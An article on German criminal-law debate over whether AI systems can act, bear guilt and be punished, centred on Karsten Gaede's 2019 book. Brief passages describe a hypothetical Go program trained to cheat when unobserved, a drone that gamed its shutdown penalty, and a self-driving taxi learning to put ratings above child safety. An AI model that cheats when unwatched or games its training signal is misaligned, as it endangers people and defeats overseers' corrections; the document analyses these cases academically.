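# Karsten Gaede on whether autonomous AI systems could bear criminal liability and punishment

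## German criminal law and the debate on robots up to 2018

Since around 2010 criminal lawyers have debated whether an AI system could itself commit a crime and deserve punishment for it. A separate, more familiar question is which human being has to answer for the harm a machine causes. Existing rules already apply to the people and companies that make, own or use the machine. Karsten Gaede, who teaches criminal law at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg, published a 97-page book on whether AI systems themselves could be punished in 2019, *Künstliche Intelligenz – Rechte und Strafen für Roboter?* ("Artificial intelligence: rights and punishments for robots?"). He works from German law, which relies heavily on a demanding concept of guilt.

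German courts convict only human beings. The Criminal Code does not explicitly exclude machines, and most definitions of offences begin with the word "whoever". The exclusion follows from the concepts judges use to decide whether a crime has taken place, and those concepts are open to some debate.

### The steps of a crime

A German court establishes a crime in three steps. It first checks whether the conduct matches the offence elements (Tatbestand), the statute's description of the crime, such as negligently causing a person's death. It then checks whether the conduct was unlawful, which it normally is unless a justification such as self-defence applies. Finally, it decides whether the offender bears personal blame, which German lawyers call guilt (Schuld). A man who attacks a passer-by in a psychotic delusion fulfils the elements of assault and acts unlawfully, so the passer-by may fight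 back. The court must still acquit the attacker because he acted without guilt.

All of this presupposes an action (Handlung), meaning conduct that criminal law can attribute to an agent. Reflexes and movements during sleep do not count, but lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about what does. In the late nineteenth century, Franz von Liszt required an impulse of the will and a bodily movement caused by it. Hans Welzel later required that the agent steer events towards a goal. Others ask whether the conduct was controllable and had significance for other people. The choice of definition rarely matters for human defendants, whose conduct nearly always satisfies all of them, but it can rule out a machine's liability at the outset.

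### Guilt

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, gave the standard definition of guilt in 1952 (BGHSt 2, 194, 200). The case concerned a lawyer who had pressured a client to pay a fee and believed this was allowed. The judges held that guilt is blameworthiness. The court reproaches offenders for deciding in favour of wrong although they could have decided in favour of the law. The judges based this reproach on the view that human beings are made for free, responsible and moral self-determination.

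§ 20 of the Criminal Code defines the same idea through its exceptions. People act without guilt if a serious mental disorder or a profound disturbance of consciousness leaves them unable to see that the act is wrong, or unable to act on that insight. Lawyers derive the two parts of the capacity for guilt (Schuldfähigkeit) from this rule: insight and control. The Code presumes both in adults and denies them to children under fourteen. It doesn't list what a being would need to have the capacity, so anyone who wants to put a robot on trial has to supply those criteria.

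The legislature could not simply drop the requirement. Under the guilt principle (Schuldprinzip), punishment requires guilt and must not be more severe than that guilt warrants. The Federal Constitutional Court treats this principle as part of the constitution, and in its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Lisbon Treaty it tied the principle to human dignity, which Article 1 of the Basic Law protects. Punishment differs from other burdens, such as taxes, because it carries blame. Blame makes sense only if those blamed determine their own conduct and can choose between right and wrong, and respecting people's dignity means treating them as able to do so. A state that blamed people for what they could not help would be using them as objects of crime policy. It is uncertain how far this reasoning applies to machines. A machine without dignity has no claim to protection from undeserved blame,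 but a court that blamed it would still have to explain what the blame meant.

Most German lawyers follow the 1952 judgment in holding a normative concept of guilt, in which guilt is blame for choosing to do wrong when one could have acted lawfully. The concept's weakness is that it assumes free will, which nobody can prove in court. Gerhard Seher, in an essay for Gless and Seelmann's collection *Intelligente Agenten und das Recht* (2016), observes that lawyers who no longer believe in free will replace it with a fiction, and that people treat one another as if they were free.

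Günther Jakobs, a criminal law theorist who taught in Bonn, developed the rival functional concept of guilt. On this view, society ascribes guilt when it needs to do so to uphold a norm that someone has broken. Seher illustrates this with the 2012 trial of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik. The dispute over Breivik's sanity can be read as being about whether society should take the killings seriously as an attack on its norms or dismiss them as madness. Critics object that Jakobs's concept makes the convict a means to other people's confidence in the law, which is hard to reconcile with the Constitutional Court's account of dignity.

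### Punishment, measures and company fines

The role of guilt depends on the purpose of punishment. Retribution justifies punishment as the deserved response to guilt, regardless of its consequences. General prevention justifies it by its effect on the public, either by deterring crime or, in the "positive" version that has dominated German theory, by restoring trust in the broken norm. Special prevention justifies it by its effect on the offender, whom the sentence should deter, reform or confine. German courts combine these aims, but guilt sets the upper limit of the sentence.

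Alongside punishment, the Criminal Code provides for measures (Maßregeln), which courts impose because a person is dangerous, without requiring guilt or expressing blame. A court can send a psychotic attacker to a psychiatric hospital, or withdraw the licence of a person unfit to drive, as long as the order is proportionate. Measures matter to the debate on robots because most of what anyone would want to do with a dangerous machine, such as reprogramming it or switching it off, resembles a measure and needs no theory of robot guilt.

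Companies are the usual comparison, because they too are non-human bearers of rights and duties. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but under § 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences the authorities can impose a non-criminal fine on a company when one of its senior people commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. These fines can be large. Volkswagen paid one billion euros in 2018 over manipulated diesel engines. Switzerland, Austria and France do hold companies criminally liable. Both sides of the robot debate tend to overlook that the German fine requires an offence by a human being inside the company, which limits the comparison because the robot cases of interest are those in which no human being has committed an offence.

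### A taxi that learned to hurry

In *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* (2017), Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law in Basel, imagines a self-driving taxi that learns from experience. For six months, passengers in a hurry have often given it bad ratings, and no child has ever jumped in front of it. The software comes to rank a passenger's obvious haste above caution towards a child playing at the roadside, though nobody programmed it to. Then a child steps into the road and the taxi runs the child over. If the manufacturer did its work properly and the operator kept to the terms of the licence, prosecutors may find no human being to charge. Suppose the child dies and they charge the taxi with negligent killing.

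Seher argues that robots cannot be criminally liable because they do not act in the legal sense. In Seher's view, law works through commands, and a command is pointless unless its addressee can understand and follow it. Conduct therefore counts as action only if an actual or possible understanding of norms has shaped it. This does not require free will, since even a fully determined mind can take in a command and reflect on it. But it does require independent access to norms, which machines lack. If the Federal Court of Justice changed the minimum distance for overtaking, a programmer would have to write the new rule into the car. Seher accepts cars that read traffic signs as a partial exception, but expects the objection to hold until machines can understand written text and television news.

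That was a fair description of software in 2016, but it no longer is, because language models now read judgments and apply them to new facts. The argument holds only if understanding a norm involves something more. Seher suggests one possibility when he discusses punishment, which is that a being must experience the command as pressure on its conduct. It is doubtful that the law of action requires this much, because the first requirement of a crime would then depend on an inner experience that courts do not examine in human defendants.

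In the same collection, Jonathan Erhardt and Martino Mona, two legal scholars in Bern, use a much less demanding concept of agency. They count a system as an agent if one can systematically explain and predict its behaviour by ascribing goals and beliefs to it. For an action in the criminal law sense, they also require the system to grasp the social consequences of its conduct at least in outline, for instance by registering how the people around it are faring. It need not care about these consequences, since the law does not require that of humans either. The machines of 2016 failed this test too, so the analysis of the taxi would end at the same step as Seher's. Unlike Seher, however, Erhardt and Mona regarded this as a shortfall that engineers could fix.

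In a 2014 article, Gless and Thomas Weigend had been cautiously willing to work with a purely descriptive concept of action. If a court accepted such a concept, it could move on to the next two steps, which would cause less trouble. The taxi caused the death, a careful driver slows down beside a playing child, and a passenger's impatience does not justify failing to do so. Judges would have to decide what standard of care applies to a machine, which is difficult but possible in principle.

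The main dispute is over guilt, which Gless does not extend to robots. Drawing on Locke, Kant and Hannah Arendt, she holds that a person in criminal law can recognize a past act as their own and judge that they should not have done it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt expressed a related idea through second-order volitions, or wishes about one's own wishes: someone who wants chocolate can ask whether it would be better not to want it. The taxi measures how well it completes its trips but does not examine whether it ought to want good ratings from people in a hurry. Gless also expects criminal law to require a general capacity for such reflection, so skill in one field, such as traffic, would not be enough.

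Erhardt and Mona accept much of that list but think machines can meet its requirements. The capacity for guilt has two parts, insight and control. For insight, they require the system to recognise what the law demands about as well as a layperson does, whether this knowledge comes from a bad conscience or a database of norms. For control, they rely on compatibilism, the view that freedom and determinism can both be true. In their version, agents are free if they respond appropriately to reasons, whatever the physical causes of their decisions.

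They sketch how such a system might develop from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo chooses only among legal moves. Its designers could add a component that works out when an illegal move would be advantageous, trained on the moments when human opponents are inattentive, and could penalize the program when it is caught. The program would then have a choice between keeping and breaking the rules, with reasons for each. The example helps explain how a machine could break rules, but it is less persuasive as an account of guilt. A program that obeys only when cheating brings no advantage is just weighing the expected gain against the penalty, whereas Gless required the ability to ask whether one should want to cheat at all.

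Whether the taxi can be guilty depends on what "could have acted otherwise" means. If it means making a choice that no prior cause determined, the taxi can never be guilty, and human guilt is hard to defend as well. If it means responding to reasons, the taxi of 2017 is not guilty because its grasp of reasons was too narrow, but a more capable successor might be. Seher denies that machines can act differently than they do, but concedes that whether people would reproach a robot that understood norms is more a psychological question than a legal one.

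### Guilt as something society ascribes

Simmler and Markwalder, two criminal lawyers at St. Gallen, made that psychological question central to their theory. In *Guilty Robots?* (2018), a revised English version of an article they had published in German in 2017, they follow Jakobs in treating freedom, personhood and guilt as things that people attribute to one another. On their view, courts do not find free will in a human defendant's brain, so its absence from a machine's circuits does not settle whether the machine can be guilty. That depends on whether the machine's conduct can undermine a norm.

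They explain this with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People adjust a cognitive expectation when events disappoint it, but they hold on to a normative expectation and insist that whoever disappointed it was in the wrong. After the accident, passengers might conclude that this model is unsafe near children and avoid it until the software changes. They would then be adjusting a cognitive expectation, which calls for a recall. A guilty verdict would serve a purpose only if the public insisted that the taxi should have known better and felt that the ban on killing would lose force without a response. Simmler and Markwalder agree that society does not see robots this way yet. Their taxi is therefore acquitted at the guilt stage, but that could change if society came to see robots differently, even if the taxi stayed the same.

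They cite companies as evidence that it can change, since most Western legal systems already blame bodies that have no consciousness. Seher applies the same functional theory but expects the public to keep regarding robots as things for the foreseeable future. Neither side has much data. Simmler and Markwalder cite a British experiment in which people tried to spare a humanoid robot's feelings, but this is weak evidence of how criminal courts will treat robots. Gless points to research suggesting that people are more likely to want to punish a machine that looks human. If that finding holds up, it is a problem for the functional theory, because guilt would then depend partly on the machine's appearance.

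### Could punishment reach a machine?

Even if the taxi were found guilty, a court would have difficulty finding a way to punish it. In medieval Europe, where courts tried animals for killing people, the jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir called the practice pointless because an animal cannot understand its execution as a punishment, as Forster and Rieder (2021) recount in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*. Seher makes the same objection to robots and goes through the purposes of punishment. Scrapping the taxi would not give the child's parents a sense that justice had been done, nor would it restore trust in a norm that nobody thought a machine had broken. Correcting the software might make the taxi safer, which is the aim of special prevention, but the taxi would not be aware of being punished.

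Simmler and Markwalder reply that punishment works mainly as a public symbol, and that a company feels nothing either. Erhardt and Mona doubt whether existing penalties suit machines but note that deterrence might work unusually well on them. A system that follows classical decision theory multiplies the penalty by the probability of detection and compares the result with the gain. If an offence is worth 10 units to it and the authorities detect one case in a hundred, any penalty above 1,000 units removes the incentive. Legislators could prevent almost any offence by raising the threatened penalty. But the guilt principle in German law forbids penalties that exceed the offender's guilt, however well they would deter. Deterrence also requires that designers have given the system something to lose, and designers with that much control could often prohibit the conduct directly.

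Gless considers preventive measures a more natural response than punishment from a continental European point of view. A car that has learned to drive badly would be retrained or taken off the road. She insists on keeping measures and punishment separate, because the public should be able to tell when the state is punishing a crime and when it is only protecting people.

### The electronic person of 2017

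The debate's best-known phrase came from a civil law proposal, made while criminal lawyers were arguing about guilt. On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution with recommendations to the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation. Members considered it appropriate to start with civil liability. They described a robot's autonomy as "of a purely technological nature" and noted that robots themselves could not be liable under existing law. They also asked whether a new legal category was needed.

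The electronic person, or e-person, appears further on, in a list of options for the Commission to examine. Members asked the Commission to consider "a specific legal status for robots in the long run", as quoted in Out-Law News's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*. The most sophisticated robots might then answer for the damage they cause. Later writers often overstated this request. Forster and Rieder, for example, write that Parliament called on the Commission to grant the status, but Parliament asked only for a study of the idea, which concerned compensation.

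The e-person is of little use for criminal liability. A fine on the taxi would fall on manufacturers and operators, because the money would come from compulsory insurance or a fund they pay into. Simmler and Markwalder add that legislators might grant robots legal status once society already regarded them as responsible, but that the status cannot create guilt. Parliament turned against legal personality for AI in October 2020, a decision that Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) criticised in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*.

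## Gaede's 2019 book on rights and punishment for AI

Gaede has held his chair at Bucerius since 2014. It also covers medical, business and tax crime, according to his *Lebenslauf* (2022). Nomos published *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2019) in a series on robotics and law. The book's subtitle calls for regulating AI "beyond its mere application". It is the only title on AI in Gaede's *Publikationsverzeichnis* (2022), a list of his academic work up to July 2022.

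### Which machines the question concerns

The book treats strong AI as a realistic prospect. The public lawyer Eifert, in *Staatliche Verantwortung für KI-Infrastrukturen und Datensicherheit*, distinguishes weak AI, which handles particular practical problems, from strong AI, whose intelligence would match or exceed human abilities. Eifert describes the far-reaching uses of strong AI as realistic projections from what weak systems can already do, and cites Gaede for a similar assessment. The citation covers only this forecast. The arguments about action, guilt and punishment that follow come from other writers and should not be read as Gaede's conclusions.

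The forecast assumes that progress in narrow systems leads towards general ones. Eifert points to the mass of available data, faster transmission, greater computing power and new combinations of learning methods. A single language model now drafts contracts, writes software and discusses ethics, so it no longer fits the description of weak AI. The objection that improving a Go program only makes it better at Go is therefore much weaker than it was in 2019.

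A more serious objection is that the forecast concerns abilities, while a criminal court needs someone to blame. But the capacity for guilt itself consists of two abilities, insight and control. If strong AI has every ability a human adult has, it has these two by definition, which settles the legal question in advance. Engineers, however, measure performance on tasks. A system could identify unlawful conduct better than most lawyers while its developers still had no idea whether that knowledge would restrain it.

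### Action

Kızılırmak's Würzburg dissertation, *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets three conditions for a robot's own liability under existing law. The robot must be able to act, be capable of guilt, and be a suitable subject for a conviction or penalty.

Kızılırmak's comparison with Turkish law shows why the analogy between companies and robots is weaker than it seems on the first condition. Companies have no bodies, yet many legal systems convict them. Turkey, like Germany, does not, but its courts can impose security measures on companies in connection with an offence. Some Turkish lawyers conclude that companies must be able to act, because the measures respond to criminal acts. Others answer that a measure against a company does not mean the company committed the act. Turkish civil law does treat companies as able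 to act through their organs, such as a board of directors. As with the German company fine, there is always a human being whose conduct counts as the company's. A robot has no such organ, so a court must find the action in the machine itself.

Like punishment, measures under the German Criminal Code presuppose an unlawful act. If a robot cannot act, a criminal court can neither sentence it nor order a measure against it. The authorities would have to take a dangerous machine out of service under product safety or police law, as they would a faulty lift.

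How close machines are to acting depends on how action is defined. Some current systems nearly meet Erhardt and Mona's definition, so the real dispute is about guilt.

### Guilt without a human mind

Kızılırmak firmly holds that no existing system can be culpable unless lawyers develop a concept of guilt very different from the traditional one, which is based on free will. Continental legal systems once punished corporations, and German law stopped doing so when Enlightenment thinkers placed individual guilt at the centre of criminal law. Supporters of robot liability can use this history to argue that the concept of guilt has changed before and could change again. This argument is limited in Germany because the Constitutional Court has since tied the guilt principle to human dignity. A legislature can redefine guilt for machines only if the new definition does not weaken the protection of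 human defendants.

Free will is the obvious obstacle to criminal liability for AI under the normative concept of guilt. Some writers would remove it by extending the law's presumption of free will to sufficiently advanced machines. The presumption in favour of human adults rests on how they experience their own choices and treat one another, and it expresses respect for them as people who can decide for themselves. None of this carries over to a machine just because it is complex, so anyone who wants to extend the presumption has to say which feature makes a machine "sufficiently" advanced and why it justifies the extension.

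Self-awareness is one candidate, and some of the writers Kızılırmak discusses would reserve legal personhood for systems that have it. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy argues instead that a system can meet the criminal law's requirements of awareness without being aware in the human sense, and could therefore commit offences intentionally or negligently. Most German lawyers, however, treat intention as part of the offence elements, so even the psychotic attacker, who acts without guilt, can act intentionally. If Hallevy is right about awareness, the robot passes the first stage of the analysis, but the court still has to examine its insight and control.

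Ying Hu's *Robot Criminals* (2019), published in the same year as Gaede's book, comes closer to answering that question. As Kızılırmak reports, Hu would confine criminal liability to "smart robots" that meet three conditions:

- Their algorithms can make significant, morally relevant decisions.
- They can communicate those decisions to human beings.
- Their operators allow them to act without immediate human supervision.

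According to Hu, such a robot can recognise when its conduct violates a moral principle that applies to its situation. This is a plausible version of insight, but it is little evidence that the robot can control its conduct. Suppose a care robot correctly reports that taking a patient's medication is wrong and takes it anyway. The mechanism that moved its arm may have had no connection to the report. In that case the robot knew the rule but could not follow it, and a court would acquit a human defendant in the same position. Prosecutors would need evidence that the robot's judgment normally governs its conduct and failed to do so here for reasons that do not excuse the robot.

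The legal theorist Ugo Pagallo thinks the usual defences, such as insanity, intoxication and mistake, could also apply to artificial agents. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that robot liability will close gaps, because when a machine causes harm, people first look for a malfunction, and a malfunction resembles insanity. Only a machine that was working properly, understood the prohibition and broke it could be guilty, which would exclude many of the accidents that prompted the debate.

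There is also no simple threshold for responsibility. Atle Søvik, another writer Kızılırmak cites, treats responsibility as a matter of degree and compares advanced robots to young people who reach the age of criminal responsibility. The comparison helps show that capacity can develop gradually, but an age limit works because humans mature at broadly similar rates. Robots have no common rate of development, and an update can suddenly change a system's abilities, so a court would have to examine the version that was running at the time of the offence.

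### Punishment, repair and shutdown

Even if a machine could be guilty, it would also have to be capable of being punished. Kızılırmak considers destruction and reprogramming, the sanctions writers mention most often, and concedes that they might serve prevention and might even look like retribution. But he denies that they would function as criminal penalties, because present software has no will of its own and cannot understand a sanction. He also cites the German textbook by Claus Roxin and Luís Greco, who consider it misleading to speak of punishing machines as long as erasing a hard drive differs from killing a person.

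Retribution is the hardest purpose of punishment to apply to AI. Deserved punishment must take away something that matters to the offender, and must do so because of the offence. Erasing a system that has no interest in continuing to exist takes nothing from it, and the loss falls on the owner, who may be innocent. A company does not suffer either, but fining it makes sense partly because the fine reaches the people who own and run it. Some writers appeal to the victims instead. Schiemann (2026), reviewing Möllenbeck's book on criminal law for machines, doubts its claim that people feel a need to see AI punished. Even a proven need would only explain why the public wants a sentence, not show that the machine deserves one. A court that gave in to it might punish a scapegoat and draw attention away from the people who built or used the system carelessly, though they would remain liable for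 their own fault under German law.

General prevention works by influencing an audience, so the machine need not suffer. If the audience is manufacturers, destroying a valuable robot may well make them more careful, but the state can deter these people more directly by fining the company. If the audience is other machines, someone has to build them so that news of the sentence affects their decisions. A language model might read about the case, but only an experiment could show whether this changed its behaviour. Positive general prevention still faces Seher's objection that a sentence cannot restore trust in a norm nobody thought the machine had broken.

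Special prevention seems the easiest purpose of punishment to apply to AI, and Möllenbeck considers it the only one that carries over. The penalty is supposed to prompt the machine to change its future conduct. Schiemann rightly objects that the book offers no technical support for this. A learning system changes when a training process adjusts it, and a court's judgment is not part of that process unless a developer includes it. Even then, the correction comes from the training and would be just as effective if nobody had pronounced the machine guilty.

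Punishment also differs from repair because it expresses blame, even when the technical operation is the same. Removing the learned preference that made Gless's taxi hurry past a child, for example, may be any of the three. It is repair if the manufacturer wants the taxi to work, and prevention if an authority orders it because the taxi is dangerous. For it to be punishment, a court would have to impose it as a burden that expresses blame for the child's death. The history of animal trials fits this distinction better than its popular version suggests, because the killings were mostly preventive despite the ceremony. Kızılırmak notes that formal trials with human-like sentences were probably rare and usually ended with people killing the animal as a precaution.

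Reprogramming, unlike imprisonment, also makes it unclear whether the offender survives the punishment. A prisoner who reforms is still the person who committed the offence and can look back on it. A machine may not be the same offender once technicians have replaced the dispositions that led it to offend, and perhaps its memory too. A penalty that left the system intact, such as a period without access to resources it values, would avoid this problem. But it would require the machine to have lasting interests of its own, in addition to insight and control.

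Criminal responsibility therefore becomes conceivable only for a machine that acts without close supervision, understands legal prohibitions, can act on that understanding, and has something to lose that it can recognise as a penalty. Göhler (2020), in *Digital challenges to personal autonomy for German criminal law*, likewise rejects robot liability only "as things stand today". Having something to lose may depend on whether the machine has interests at all, whereas engineers can test the other conditions. A functional theorist would reject the list and ask only whether society treats the machine as responsible.

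### Does punishment presuppose rights?

Kızılırmak adopts the view that personhood is necessary but not sufficient for criminal liability. The claim that it is not sufficient matches Simmler and Markwalder's point that legal status cannot create guilt. Infants, for example, have rights but cannot be guilty. New Zealand has recognised a river as a legal person, but nobody expects it to stand trial.

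The first half is harder to establish. A fine takes property and a prison sentence takes liberty, so a court has nothing to take from a being that legally has neither. A criminal trial also gives the accused the right to be heard and to contest the evidence. But slave-holding societies punished people whom the law otherwise treated as property, so a state evidently can punish without granting rights. The connection between punishment and rights is therefore a moral one. If a being is capable of guilt, it is wrong to hold it to legal duties while denying it legal protection.

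Supporters of robot punishment seldom stress that, by this reasoning, a machine that really could determine its own conduct would have a claim not to be blamed undeservedly, and probably a claim not to be erased for convenience. Its owners could no longer treat every shutdown as maintenance. A stronger case for punishing a machine therefore weakens the case for the simple technical responses that make punishment unnecessary today.

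The rights could differ from human ones. Susanne Beck, a criminal lawyer who co-edits the series in which Gaede's book appeared, has distinguished several possible statuses for robots: property, a messenger or representative, a protected position like that of animals, limited rights and duties like a company's, and comprehensive ones like a human being's. Only the last two are of much use for punishment, because the others impose no duties on the robot itself. Even then, a legislature would have to choose rights that suit machines. Kızılırmak warns against assuming that robots expect privacy or dignity.

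Such a status could also serve only to provide compensation. Beck has outlined an electronic person with a registration number and a fund to which programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users contribute in proportion to the risk. The fund would pay when the machine has clearly caused damage and nobody can prove human fault. Wendehorst (2020), a professor of civil law in Vienna, rejects the electronic person even for this purpose. She attributes any gaps in liability to other causes, such as the difficulty of finding the source of damage among networked devices, which a new legal person would not remove.

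### Regulating AI beyond its application

It is unclear from the subtitle's plea which rules Gaede wants or how he derives them from the question of punishment. But that question does suggest an argument for regulating development. Rules on application govern what a system may be used for, such as driving a taxi or advising investors. Several of the conditions for guilt arise earlier, when developers decide whether to give a system lasting goals, something to lose and the freedom to act unsupervised. By the time a court has to decide whether the system can be guilty, developers have already created a being that may have claims of its own. A legislature that wanted to avoid or prepare for this situation would have to regulate the design and training of such systems as well as their use.

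Eifert gives constitutional reasons why this would be a task for legislators. The state has a duty to protect people's basic rights as technology develops, but it has considerable freedom in how it does so, and more when the future is uncertain. He warns against deriving detailed technical requirements directly from guarantees such as human dignity. The existing tools he recommends include regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product for a limited time under close supervision. The company and the authority agree in advance on the test procedure and, if necessary, an exit strategy. After an evaluation, they decide how to proceed.

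A sandbox suits a product whose risks appear in use, but it is less suited to deciding whether anyone should build a machine that can be guilty, because the test would begin after the machine existed. A critic could also deny that legislators can regulate the capacity for guilt at all, since learning systems acquire abilities that nobody specified. A ban on designing such machines would then miss those that develop by accident, and authorities would have to examine systems during training for signs of the relevant abilities. They could test whether a system knows norms and whether that knowledge influences its conduct. Testing whether it has anything to lose would be much harder, and without an answer they could not tell whether they were regulating a dangerous product or a possible bearer of rights.

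## Arguments for and against punishing AI, 2020 to 2026

Most criminal lawyers who have written books on AI since 2020 deny that an AI system could itself be liable. In *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of one of the exceptions, Spilgies (2026) calls this the prevailing view. He names six monographs from 2021 to 2025, by Lohmann, Woltmann, Ibold, Schäfer, Preetz and Simmler, that reject such liability both under present law and as a reform.

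At least some of the majority seem to reject guilt for existing machines rather than for machines in general. Spilgies notes that Woltmann would still give robots a partial legal status. Kızılırmak cites a passage in Ibold's book for the view that future systems might become complex enough to bear responsibility.

### Why the majority says no

Kızılırmak thinks the analysis should end at the first step, whether an AI system can act. It does not meet Welzel's definition of action because humans set its objectives. Others define action as an expression of personality, and a machine has no personality. Liszt's older definition, based on the will, could more easily cover AI systems, and Kızılırmak concedes that lawyers disagree about systems that follow no fixed commands. But he finds that today's systems form no will of their own and so cannot act.

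The point about goals is weaker than it looks, because employees also pursue goals that others have set, and Kızılırmak himself observes that AI systems identify subtasks and carry them out unaided. He also argues that a future machine with legal rules in its software would have only the illusion of understanding them. If so, no behaviour could count as evidence of understanding, which makes the claim impossible to test. He supports it with a 2025 study in which Apple researchers argued that language models do not really reason, a position that progress since then has made hard to defend. Eric Hilgendorf, who supervised the dissertation, is more flexible and holds that lawyers may reinterpret a concept such as action when new circumstances require it.

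Other opponents of machine liability concede this point. The 2024 article *‘Hard AI Crime’* finds it plausible that certain advanced AI agents can fulfil both the physical part of a crime and the intent. It identifies guilt as the obstacle, because an offender who intends a result deserves blame for it only if they have the capacities of a moral agent.

Frauke Rostalski, a professor of criminal law in Cologne, reaches the same result by considering what purpose robot responsibility would serve. In an October 2020 interview, which Wendland, Lahn and Vetter (2021) edited under the title *Wir müssen auf Weitsicht fahren und fragen*, she describes responsibility as something people ascribe to one another. When a robot injures someone, she says, most people's natural impulse is to blame the human behind it, and as long as they do, a concept of robot responsibility would have no useful function.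 She limits this judgement to the present. Gaede's question covers rights as well as punishments, and Rostalski thinks responsibility brings rights with it, so a responsible robot would also have interests that others must protect. She adds that a robot could acquire rights without responsibility if it were able to suffer, as animals are.

Monika Simmler's 2025 book on criminal responsibility when humans and machines work together, *Strafrechtliche Verantwortung beim Zusammenwirken von Mensch und Maschine*, raises the question of whether she has changed her mind. In their earlier articles, Simmler and Markwalder thought that robots might well become guilty in future, but Spilgies now counts her among those who reject machine liability even as a reform. The two positions could be consistent, because the earlier theory already implied that a statute cannot create guilt that society does not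 ascribe. Someone who still held that theory could oppose legislation today and expect a different answer later. Still, Spilgies's classification shows that the best-known functional argument for guilty robots no longer leads to a demand for new law.

For harm for which nobody is liable, Göhler suggests limiting the criminal liability of individual robot users, which would shift part of the risk to society, and relying on legal measures outside criminal law. Some injuries would then have no offender, as is already true of many accidents. She does not consider punishing machines feasible at present, and her proposal makes it less urgent. It also challenges the premise, shared by most supporters of machine punishment, that someone should be punished for every serious harm.

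Thomas Weigend, who wrote the 2014 article with Gless, considers it neither coherent nor practicable to punish robots at present (*Forms of Robot Liability*, 2024). Sanctions work on companies through their managers, who can respond to the threat of a fine, compensate victims and improve how the company operates. Robots can do none of this, although people can reprogram or supervise them. Retribution would also require a robot that could in some way feel punished and connect the sanction with what it had done. Weigend does not rule out that the "grandchildren" of today's robots will be sensitive to blame.

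Gaede calls Simmler and Markwalder's theory probably the most sophisticated argument for robot liability and admits that nobody can disprove a prediction about what society will come to expect of robots. He objects that "criminal sanctions" would be an old-fashioned name for whatever such a society imposed, because the term relies on censure and moral blame. This is a fair challenge to the functional view, whose supporters need to explain why a response to a robot's conduct should be a criminal conviction if it only has to stabilise a norm.

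### A survey on the wish to punish

Weigend also reports that a fairly large share of the public supports punishing robots, even though many people know that doing so would not achieve the usual purposes of punishment. He cites a survey by Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*. They asked 3,559 participants across two studies for their views on electronic legal personhood compared with existing models of liability.

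The participants wanted to punish automated agents although they did not think the agents had mental states. They did not believe punishment would deter the agents or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to give the agents physical independence or assets, which the researchers regard as preconditions of legal punishment.

The result complicates Rostalski's claim about people's natural impulse but does not refute it, since someone can want to punish both the robot and its maker. It gives only limited support to the functional theory of guilt, which requires people to treat the machine as an agent who should have known better. Wanting to punish a machine without believing it has a mind may be closer to anger about the harm. Under the normative concept of guilt, the survey has no bearing on whether a machine is guilty.

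### Möllenbeck's criminal law for machines

Lisa Möllenbeck gives the wish to punish much more weight in her dissertation *Maschinenstrafrecht* ("Criminal law for machines", 2025). According to Schiemann's review, Möllenbeck deals with systems that learn and whose decisions do not depend entirely on human input. Anyone who deliberately uses such a system to commit a crime is liable as usual. Negligence is harder to establish because it requires foreseeable harm, and a learning system can act in so many ways that people can hardly foresee its particular mistake. Under the guilt principle, legislators cannot solve the problem by punishing people who are not at fault.

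Möllenbeck sees good reasons to treat an AI system's activity as equivalent to human action. She also finds it arguable that a sufficiently complex system thinks as people do, but concludes that machines are still too different from humans to be guilty under present law. She therefore disagrees with Kızılırmak about action but agrees with the majority about the guilt of existing machines.

Möllenbeck argues for a separate statute because of what she calls a "retribution gap" (Vergeltungslücke), in which people feel a need to punish the AI and present law does not meet that need. Schiemann doubts that people have this need. The findings of Lima and colleagues count against that doubt, but they give Möllenbeck's argument little support because the participants did not expect punishment to achieve retribution.

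A bigger problem is that Möllenbeck's remedy would not close the gap that was supposed to justify the statute. She wants the state to reprogram the offending system, or to oblige its programmer or manufacturer to do so. This would not be a punishment, and she assigns it to a form of disciplinary law, partly because criminal law should be the last resort. But a correction that expresses no blame cannot satisfy a desire for retribution. Schiemann adds that disciplinary law protects particular institutions, such as the civil service, against breaches of duty by their own members. It is unclear which institution an AI system would belong to. Schiemann prefers another idea in the book, a form of liability law combined with powers of control.

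Special prevention, the one purpose of punishment that Möllenbeck carries over to machines, also depends on technical details. Weigend recounts an experiment in which people trained a drone to stay within a circle and head for its centre. Whenever the drone left the circle, it shut off and someone carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out whenever it came close to the edge, because the shutdown that looked like a penalty led to its being carried back, which worked as a reward. A court that sanctioned a learning system could easily make the same mistake, and it would have to ask engineers what the system was likely to learn.

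### Quarck's case for punishing strong AI

Lasse Ferdinand Quarck makes a more ambitious argument in his Kiel dissertation *Die künstliche Intelligenz in der Strafrechtsdogmatik* (2025). He holds that strong AI could both act and be guilty, and he wants legislators to recognise it as an e-person, either in the Criminal Code or in a separate code for AI. Like Gaede, he considers strong AI a realistic prospect. He expects it to take some decades, an estimate that now looks too cautious. He also says most AI researchers agree that strong AI is only a matter of time. According to Spilgies, none of the three authors Quarck cites supports this, and one writes that experts disagree about whether superintelligence is achievable.

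Quarck considers cases in which manufacturers, programmers and users have all taken the necessary care. The law then treats the remaining danger as a permitted risk, and nobody is liable for negligence. Quarck finds this gap in liability intolerable on grounds of positive general prevention, because wrongdoing that met with no response would weaken people's trust in the norm.

Spilgies replies that Quarck assumes the need for punishment when he has to prove it. By the same reasoning, one could demand punishment for the harm that children do. Trust in a norm suffers only if people think that whoever broke it can challenge its validity, and whether they see robots this way is the question in dispute. Quarck himself makes a similar point in criticising the functional concept of guilt, that a need for punishment can arise only where guilt is attributable. Spilgies's objection is convincing, and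 Göhler's proposal also shows that a legal system can accept harm without an offender and respond to it by means other than punishment.

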